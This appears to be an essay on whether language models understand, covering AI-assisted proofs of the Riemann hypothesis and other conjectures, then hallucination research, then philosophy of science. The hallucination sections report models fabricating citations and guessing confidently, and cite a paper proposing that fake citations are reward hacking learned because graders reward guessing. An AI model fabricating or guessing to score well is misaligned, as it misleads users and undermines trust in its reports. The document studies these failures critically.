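The class group measures how badly unique factorization fails in a number system. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for systems based on the square root of a negative number, the part of the class group linked to any odd prime has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved this for the prime 3 in 1971, but for 5 they could not even show that the average stays below some limit, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Google DeepMind's system, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved that this average is 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits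 the system with the initial discovery and the later advances, under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, so adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. If π(x) is the true count, the Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that, for some constant C,

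|π(x) − ∫₂ˣ dt / ln t| ≤ C √x ln x

The estimate for the number of primes up to a million is about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, in a different form.

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it for months with an unreleased Claude model. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he combined two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the analogous situation for the primes. Then, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

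Alpöge gives one example. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for polynomials, and a proof by Sergei Stepanov relied on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. Taking the derivative can detect a double zero, but a whole number has no derivative. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would imitate multiplicity. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or a thousand links for a million numbers. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He works for the company that sells Claude, so his account is not neutral, but others can check its mathematical claim.

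The proof has no readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". He instead published 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

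A day later, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where number theorists had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put it there.
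2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The theorem it proves is that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. These checks make a mistake very unlikely.

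### Is a new proof still a remix?

Someone who doubts that language models understand could argue, in line with the "stochastic parrots" paper, that the new proofs are a remix of training data. How serious this objection is depends on which results it rules out.

In the loosest sense, every proof is a remix. A proof in Lean combines a few basic rules, and a proof by a human mathematician combines older definitions and theorems. A remix in this sense can still be a discovery if it settles a question that had been open for 167 years.

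The strict version of the claim, that the model reproduces passages with small changes, is false. It implies that a model can prove a theorem only if something close to the proof is already in print, and no proof of the Riemann hypothesis was. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been working on a different proof, but a 940-page draft appeared only on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and Masullo describes it as far from ready.

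An intermediate version of the prediction is that models can combine published ideas but not come up with new ones. The Riemann proof gives this some support, since it descends from Stepanov's argument and, according to a number theorist quoted by Quanta, draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, had heard of no new technique or concept in it, whereas Alpöge calls one of the ideas he started from "new and shocking". Other mathematicians can settle this once they have worked through the proof.

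OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about which approximate answers are hard to compute, is a better counterexample. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for most of her career, read the proof the night it was released and told her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive construction unlike the codes specialists normally use. He published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She also found the paper horribly written, which makes her remark about its novelty more credible.

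### What the network contributes

Marcus calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks current AI could not have found it without Alpöge. He also stresses that the proof depended on Lean, which follows explicit rules, and on Mathlib, which hundreds or thousands of people built over years. He compares the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little outside chess.

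A rough calculation shows how the network and the checker divide the work. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible moves at each step and only one that works. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. If a network picks the right move 90% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds with probability

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027

or about once in 38,000 tries. A computer can make that many tries, and a checker can pick out the one that worked. Without the network the search is hopeless, and without the checker nobody knows which attempt to believe. Real proofs have many routes and partial successes, so the numbers are only illustrative.

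The Olympiad models of 2025 wrote correct proofs without a proof checker. But Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that researchers have had to retract several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, but none that had them.

Marcus is probably right that Claude needed Alpöge for the Riemann hypothesis, but his point is weaker as a general claim about research. Five days after that proof, Google published six papers by the system it later used for Cohen–Lenstra. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that people only wrote the initial prompt. One paper proves that a computer can split whole numbers into primes faster than the previous best proof, from 1992, had shown.

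The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak. IBM built that machine for chess, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also write software and hold conversations. Marcus's better argument is that mathematics, unlike most fields, allows exact checking. He says he predicted in 2024 that this would make AI more useful in mathematics than elsewhere, and that forecast has held up so far.

None of these systems is a pure language model, so the proofs do not test Bender and Koller's thesis. Researchers could test it by putting a base model through the same loop of attempts and checks. Comparing its results with the finished system's would show how much of the success comes from predicting text.

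### Symbols and numbers

Deflationists can also argue that mathematics is a game with symbols. On this view, a system can excel at it without connecting any word to anything in the world, so its success in mathematics is not evidence that it understands what words mean.

Bender and Koller cannot easily use this defence, because they treated arithmetic as a world that words have to be connected to. If that world is outside language, so are the primes, and Claude helped discover a fact about them. If arithmetic is only rules for symbols, GPT-2's wrong answers were never evidence that it had not learned meaning. A sceptic can hold either position but needs to apply it to failures as well as successes.

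The first of the four checks gives the sceptic a better argument. Lean can establish that one string of symbols follows from others, but people had to read the definitions to judge whether the symbols describe prime numbers. This shows that Lean doesn't understand what its statements are about. It is much less clear that Claude lacks this understanding, since it had worked on the strategy with Alpöge as well as on the code.

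### Ability and understanding

A valid proof is evidence that a system understands a theorem only because of how the system found it. A program could list every possible Lean text in order of length and would eventually reach a proof of any theorem that has one. This would take unimaginably long, and nobody would credit the program with insight.

Someone who understands a proof can usually pick out its main idea, explain it to others and say what would fail if an assumption were dropped. The evidence on these abilities is mixed. Claude's proposal about the length of the chain suggests it grasped the main idea. When Moshkovitz could not follow the Unique Games paper, she asked OpenAI's Astra to state what one part of the construction guarantees, and it did so by combining claims scattered through the text. But the paper cites irrelevant work and relies on earlier results without explaining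 why they apply. A mathematician who understood an argument deeply would not normally need 250,000 pages to write it down.

Researchers could test the last of the three abilities by removing an assumption from a theorem a model has proved, so that the theorem becomes false. The model would have to name the first step that fails and give a counterexample, and Lean could check both. A system that had only found the proof by chance should do badly, so this test would distinguish between the two views better than another proof would.

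No theorem could refute some of the sceptical claims. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so the Riemann code does not count as one. Their claim is about what people understand, so it would be true today even if Claude understood the argument perfectly. It may not stay true, since Aaronson expects mathematicians to extract and rebuild the ideas over the coming years. Floridi protected his view in another way. In a later essay, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, he listed trouble with simple mathematics among the signs that models understand nothing, but added that most such errors are like zero-day exploits, security flaws that last only until somebody fixes them. Errors that he expects developers to fix are weak evidence that models will never understand.

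Most of the claims that risked being proved wrong have failed. Models can find proofs that are not in their training data and settle questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. In a 2024 rebuke, Marcus said the public should not be led to expect an AI solution of the Riemann hypothesis, and that solution came 26 months later. He can still say that a person guided the work, but the 2024 dispute was about whether AI would solve the problem.

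## Hallucination

A proof checker can reject Claude's bad attempts at a theorem, but most questions about the world have no similar check. If someone asks a language model for the title of an obscure dissertation, it may invent one. Researchers call this a hallucination, a fluent and confident statement that is false or made up. Sceptics have treated hallucination as a plain sign that these systems don't understand what they write, while some leaders of AI companies forecast that it would soon be a minor problem.

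### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

Marcus traces his forecast to a 2001 book, in which he argued that neural networks without separate records for individuals would confuse what is true of one person with what is true of similar people. At the start of 2024 he predicted that nobody would find a robust solution that year. In 2023 Emily Bender told the Associated Press, "This isn't fixable" (O'Brien 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*). She added that if developers made the models right more often, the remaining errors would probably be harder to notice because they would be more obscure.

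The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected to the word "hallucination" in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They used Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who cares what the truth is and hides it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care. They argued that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of everything it produces, including the sentences that happen to be true, and that "hallucination" wrongly suggests it normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it.

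Optimists predicted when hallucination would decline. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this. Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* quotes posts in which Marcus says Suleyman then defined "largely eliminated" to allow a model that is still wrong 20% of the time. Also in June 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told an audience in Delhi that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer talk about it.

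Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which sells a language model, agreed with Bender that errors would continue. She told O'Brien that models are designed to predict the next word, so "there will be some rate" at which they do it inaccurately. Continued hallucination in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether models understand. Marcus's forecast for 2024 was right, and even a critic who gave him 3.25 out of 7 for that year's predictions accepted it, but many people who disagree with him about understanding would have made the same forecast.

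### LeCun's compounding argument

Yann LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect more than occasional errors. A language model writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. Let *e* be the probability that any given token leaves the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is entirely correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. LeCun wrote that training can make *e* smaller but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely".

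The formula holds only if errors are independent, so that a mistake is equally likely at every token whatever came before. Suppose instead that a model makes no mistakes on familiar subjects, which account for nine answers in ten, and gets 10% of tokens wrong on unfamiliar ones. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of the 100-token answers are entirely correct. This is closer to how models fail, since they make far more mistakes about obscure people than about capital cities.

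The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. A model that writes out its working can notice a slip and correct it. If it goes wrong with probability *e* at each token and gets back on track with probability *r*, then in a long text the chance that it is on track at any moment settles at

r / (e + r)

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, this is about 91%, no matter how long the text gets. The text will contain mistakes, but the final answer can still be right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, also accepts LeCun's algebra and asks whether real systems behave as it assumes, particularly those with a program checking their output.

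*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether the training data might pull a model back towards the truth. But LeCun kept his conclusion. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that in his September 2025 slides, he still described autoregressive LLMs as doomed and wrote that they "cannot be made factual".

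Reasoning models are the best test of LeCun's formula, because they write far more tokens before answering than earlier models did. Under the formula, a model would need an error rate below 0.007% per token to be right half the time after 10,000 tokens. Accuracy would also always fall as the text got longer, yet these models do better when they write more. For example, when asked to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably got 1.

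Errors do compound in some conditions. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT would give a wrong yes-or-no answer and then support it with further false statements. The errors were dependent, and the first led to more. GPT-4 recognised 87% of the false statements as wrong when shown them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. The Tower of Hanoi results are another case, since one wrong move among a thousand ruins the solution. LeCun's argument fits long, unchecked tasks fairly well, but his general forecast that accuracy must fall with length was wrong.

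### Why predicting text produces false facts

In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave a more careful explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, linking writing false statements to failing to recognise them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and come from the training text, and half are random plausible falsehoods, such as a real person's name with the wrong birthday. Any language model can take this test by labelling a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold, and false otherwise.

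Let *J* be the share of statements that the model misjudges. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of false statements it produces when it writes freely is at least

2J − |V| / |E| − δ

Here *|V|* is the number of valid statements and *|E|* the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays the ratio is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between how often the model writes statements that it rates above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero because it trains the model to match the frequencies in that text.

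Suppose a model judges four fifths of the statements perfectly and can only guess about the rest. It gets about half of those wrong, so its error rate in judging statements, *J*, is about 10%, and at least about 20% of what it writes will be false.

Facts such as birthdays can't be worked out from a pattern, and for them the bound is simpler. A pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts seen once indicates how many facts the training data missed, and a model can only guess at those. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had proved an earlier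 version that did not cover questions from users or the answer "I don't know".

That title can mislead, because the theorem covers only models that match the statistics of text, which is what pretraining aims for. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Avoiding hallucination reduces breadth, because a model that gives only the answers it is confident in leaves out many true things.

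The bound also doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. It is uninformative about capital cities, which appear many times in the training text. Published papers usually appear many times too, on their authors' websites, in databases and in other papers, yet models are notorious for hallucinating academic references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, suggests that a neural network is a worse way of storing titles than a database.

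*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework has no notion of truth apart from the training text. A model trained only on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 theorem avoids this by treating statements as valid or false from the start, but it assumes that the training data contains no errors. Real training data does, so actual hallucination rates could be higher.

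The theorem's proof does not depend on a model writing one word at a time, which Kalai and colleagues remark that people also do. Any learner that tried to reproduce the full range of what people say about birthdays, after reading a limited number of examples, would make the same errors whether or not it understood what a birthday is. The theorem therefore does not prove that text prediction is the wrong foundation, though sceptics might read it that way.

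### Grading that rewards guessing

The theorem explains why base models invent facts, but developers train chatbots further, partly to stop this. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations largely on how people score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it will score higher than a model that declines to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they favour versions that guess.

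They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and declining scores zero, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, if it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table adds the score each model would get with penalties for wrong answers.

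| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

Under the usual scoring, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it gives nearly three times as many false answers as the other model. With any penalty in the table, both models would score higher by declining every question.

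In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Readers can calculate the share of wrong answers from the published scores.

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
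| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The remedy removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models, but it lowered every model's accuracy, which is the number companies advertise. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the remedy improved every model's score. This supports their account of the incentives, though it doesn't show how much hallucination better scoring would prevent. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, which has an interest in describing hallucination as a problem with tests rather than with its product.

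The same reasoning may apply to fake citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes that models learn to fabricate them in training, because a made-up citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check. If so, a bigger model would not necessarily stop fabricating them.

### Measured rates

Models are much better at summarising a document they are given than at recalling facts from their training, and the questions differ from test to test, so a single overall hallucination rate means little.

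| Task | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: OpenAI's questions about people (PersonQA), share hallucinated | 2024 | o1: 16% |
| Same test | April 2025 | o3: 33%; o4-mini: 48% |
| Recall: AA-Omniscience, wrong answers as a share of questions the model did not get right | June 2026 | GPT-5.5: 86%; Claude Fable 5: 48%; Claude Opus 4.8: 36%; GLM-5.2: 28% |
| Academic references, share invented | 2023 | GPT-3.5: 55%; GPT-4: 18% |
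| Biomedical references, share accurate | September 2026 | 10.2% to 98.4% across 26 models |
| Legal research tools that search documents, share of answers with errors | 2024 | 17% to 34% |
| Summaries of a given text (Vectara), share with unsupported claims | November 2023 | GPT-4: 3% |
| Same, harder documents | July 2026 | GPT-5.4: 7%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 3.3% |

The rise in 2025 surprised many people because o3 and o4-mini were newer than o1 and better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI attributed o3's result to its making more claims overall, both right and wrong. It did answer 59% of the PersonQA questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1. That explanation doesn't fit o4-mini, which got only 36% right. Reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for declining would produce this behaviour, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. Summaries show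 a similar pattern. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 added unsupported claims to 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, its predecessor without the reasoning training.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics from the firm Artificial Analysis, which reports how many questions a model gets right and how it behaves on the rest. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate was 86%, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). This means that it answered wrongly on 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 37% of all questions, and declined only about 6%. The main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives GPT-5.5 about 20 out of a possible 100. In November 2025, the best models scored only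 slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

The newest figures are better, though less certain. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest accuracy in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but accuracy doesn't measure how often they guess. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports the rate for Google's model as a share of factual questions, which is not how Artificial Analysis defines it. If 4.2% is the share of all questions, and the model got between 45% and 60% right, then it gave wrong answers to about 8% to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Either way, the figure is far below GPT-5.5's.

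Invented references have become much rarer in the best models. TechInsider, a Russian magazine, reports that Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague repeated the prompts from 50 well-known findings about language models on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the reported behaviours had practically disappeared, after about 16 months on average, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Weaker models still invent them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found a nearly tenfold range in accuracy and concluded that no single rate describes language models as a class. The false references bore little resemblance to known fabrications that the researchers had planted in some of the prompts, which suggests that the models were making up new ones.

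Web search reduces hallucination, but a model can search badly or misread what it finds. The Taiwanese article *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026) cites an unnamed study from February 2026 in which the best model still hallucinated 30.2% of the time with search on. Kalai and colleagues note that a search sometimes finds nothing, and a model trained with the usual scoring is still rewarded for guessing when that happens.

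Models also sometimes get very easy questions wrong. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, a competitor's model got the top score, 92.4%.

By these figures, Altman was right that hallucination would improve but wrong that people would stop talking about it. Two years after his remark, OpenAI had just released models that hallucinated more than their predecessor. Whether Suleyman's forecast came true depends on the test. With his threshold of 20%, GPT-4 had already passed on summaries in 2023, but o4-mini failed badly on recall in 2025. Bender's prediction about obscure errors has held up well, and it agrees with the theorem, since rarely mentioned facts are hard for a model to learn and also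 hard for a reader to check. Lawyers keep running into such errors. Voss cites a public tracker that had listed 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Far more lawyers were using AI by then, so the rate per question may still have fallen.

### Signs that a model can tell what it doesn't know

Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. If that were true of language models in general, their internal states should be no different when they recall an answer than when they invent one. Researchers have looked for such a difference in several ways.

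A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also asked a model for the probability that its own answers were true, and these probabilities were informative too. They then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, although the models were less well calibrated on them.

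OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 found that the base model, which was trained only to predict text, was similarly well calibrated, and that calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. A calibrated model can still hallucinate. If a base model gives each of 365 dates a probability of about 1/365, those probabilities correctly represent its uncertainty. But the program has to pick one date to continue the text, and the reader sees only that date.

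Asking several times brings the uncertainty back into view. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes this kind of hallucination as confabulation, in which a model without the necessary knowledge gives arbitrary or incompatible answers to the same question. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford turned it into a detector called semantic entropy. They sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

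−Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*. If ten answers all mean "Paris", the result is 0. If they split evenly among five different cities, it is about 1.6. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the method gave the incorrect one the higher score about 79% of the time, while the same calculation without grouping by meaning managed about 69%. It cannot catch a false belief that a model repeats every time.

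The most direct evidence comes from Javier Ferrando and colleagues, who found features inside Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to names the model recognises, and others that respond to names it doesn't. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chatbot decline questions about famous people, and strengthening a "known" one made it invent details about people who don't exist. The researchers found these features in the base model, so they came from pretraining, and later training apparently used them.

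Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. By default, a group of features pushes the model to say that it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress this. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, Claude declined to answer. After the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it claimed that he played chess. The same mechanism also explains some natural hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous one that he did not write, because recognising his name had suppressed the refusal although it didn't know the answer.

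These results refute the strong claim that models have no information about the limits of their knowledge, but they don't show that models use it well. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated even questions it had answered wrongly as very easy. All four models in the *Nature* study scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater's claim that chatbots are indifferent to truth is false if it means that truth makes no difference to what they write, because a feature that tracks whether Claude knows someone affects whether it answers. These experiments don't test whether Claude cares about the truth in the way an honest person does, so the claim could still be true in that sense. Hicks and colleagues' paper came out two years after Kadavath and colleagues' results, so it can't count as a forecast of what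 such tests would find.

### Size and self-knowledge

The simplest optimistic forecast was that hallucination would disappear as models grew. Size does help with recall. In the biomedical study, when a developer supplied models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. But a larger model isn't necessarily better at declining questions it can't answer. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion weights, had a far lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 94% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

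Another experiment, in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, tested only whether 57 models would decline to answer questions about 200 microbes with invented Latin names. The instructions allowed "NA" as an answer for an unknown species. The models declined 66% of the time and made something up 33.6% of the time. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano declined 99.5% of the time, slightly more than the much larger gpt-5 at 97.5%. Another small model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, declined only 8% of the time.

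OpenAI's blog post gives a reason size might matter little here. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The differences between models of similar size suggest that training and scoring matter more than scale. This counts against the forecast that scale would be enough, but only mildly against the inflationary view, which doesn't imply that a system that understands language will decline questions it can't answer.

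### People who make things up

Neurologists used the word "confabulation" long before computer scientists did. When asked what they did yesterday, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often caused by alcoholism, may describe in detail events that never happened, even though they understand the question and aren't lying.

Healthy people do milder versions of this. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewers first asked whether they had thought about the issue. The one-third share happens to be close to the models' 33.6% for invented microbes, but giving an opinion commits a person to less than making a claim about a species, and the models were explicitly allowed to decline.

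People also invent explanations of their own behaviour. Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. In one patient, he showed a chicken's claw to the half that controls speech and a snowy scene to the other half. The patient's left hand, which that other half controls, chose a picture of a shovel. Asked why, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something comparable when Anthropic asked how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of carrying the one, but its internal activity showed two parallel routes, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit.

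The comparison with people has limits. Most healthy adults will say they don't know a stranger's birthday, and they rarely invent a journal article with volume and page numbers. Models in 2023 often invented such articles, and some still do in 2026. A sceptic can fairly say that people normally have a sense of whether they remember something, while models have a weaker one that their training often overrides.

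Gazzaniga's patient was wrong about why he had chosen the shovel, but that doesn't show he didn't know what a shovel was. Similarly, a model that invents a dissertation title lacks a fact and doesn't indicate that it lacks it. This makes the model unreliable, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the question. An irrelevant answer, such as a recipe, would be stronger evidence of misunderstanding.

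## How each side protected its view

Sceptics kept the deflationary view after GPT-3 learned to add, and defenders kept the inflationary view after chatbots got the surgeon riddle wrong. Each side had explanations for the result that counted against its view. Some explanations were good and some were excuses, and philosophers of science have worked out a way to tell the difference.

### Why a failed prediction need not sink a view

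In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. The philosopher W. V. Quine took the idea further in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. A view V yields a prediction P only together with auxiliary hypotheses, here A₁ and A₂:

(V and A₁ and A₂) → P

If a prediction based on a view and two further assumptions turns out to be false, then at least one of the three is false, but logic alone can't determine which. Anyone can therefore keep the view by giving up one of the assumptions, as Bender and Koller could after their forecast about arithmetic failed.

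Protecting a view against contrary evidence is sometimes the right thing to do. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that spot. Le Verrier later tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit didn't fit either, and proposed a planet called Vulcan close to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it. In 1915 Einstein showed that Mercury's orbit didn't fit because Newton's law of gravity was inaccurate.

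The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a rule for such cases in 1970. A change that rescues a view is progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them turn out to be true. It is degenerating if it only explains away the failure. Le Verrier's proposal of Neptune was progressive and his proposal of Vulcan was not, although both were reasonable guesses at the time.

In the argument over language models, seven such changes come up again and again. Each has consequences that somebody can check.

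| Explanation | Side | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was in the training data | Deflationary | The model does worse on fresh questions and may be able to recite the old ones |
| It was never a real test | Deflationary | Systems that pass it fail other tests of the same ability |
| The system isn't a pure language model | Deflationary | Models straight from pretraining fail where chatbots succeed |
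| The prompt was bad | Inflationary | Better wording also helps on questions nobody used to choose it |
| The tokeniser hid the letters | Inflationary | The model does better when it can see the letters |
| The ability is there, but something got in the way | Inflationary | Researchers can find the obstacle, and removing it helps |
| People fail too | Inflationary | People who take the same test make similar mistakes |

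### Answers in the training data

Researchers can check whether a model has memorised a test by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores, but the new questions must be no harder than the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. Other people who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. GPT-2, which is older than GSM8K and so can't have memorised it, did about equally well on both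 sets.

Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems than on the old ones. Microsoft's Phi models and most of those from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 lost little or no accuracy. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it. But even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved over half of the new problems.

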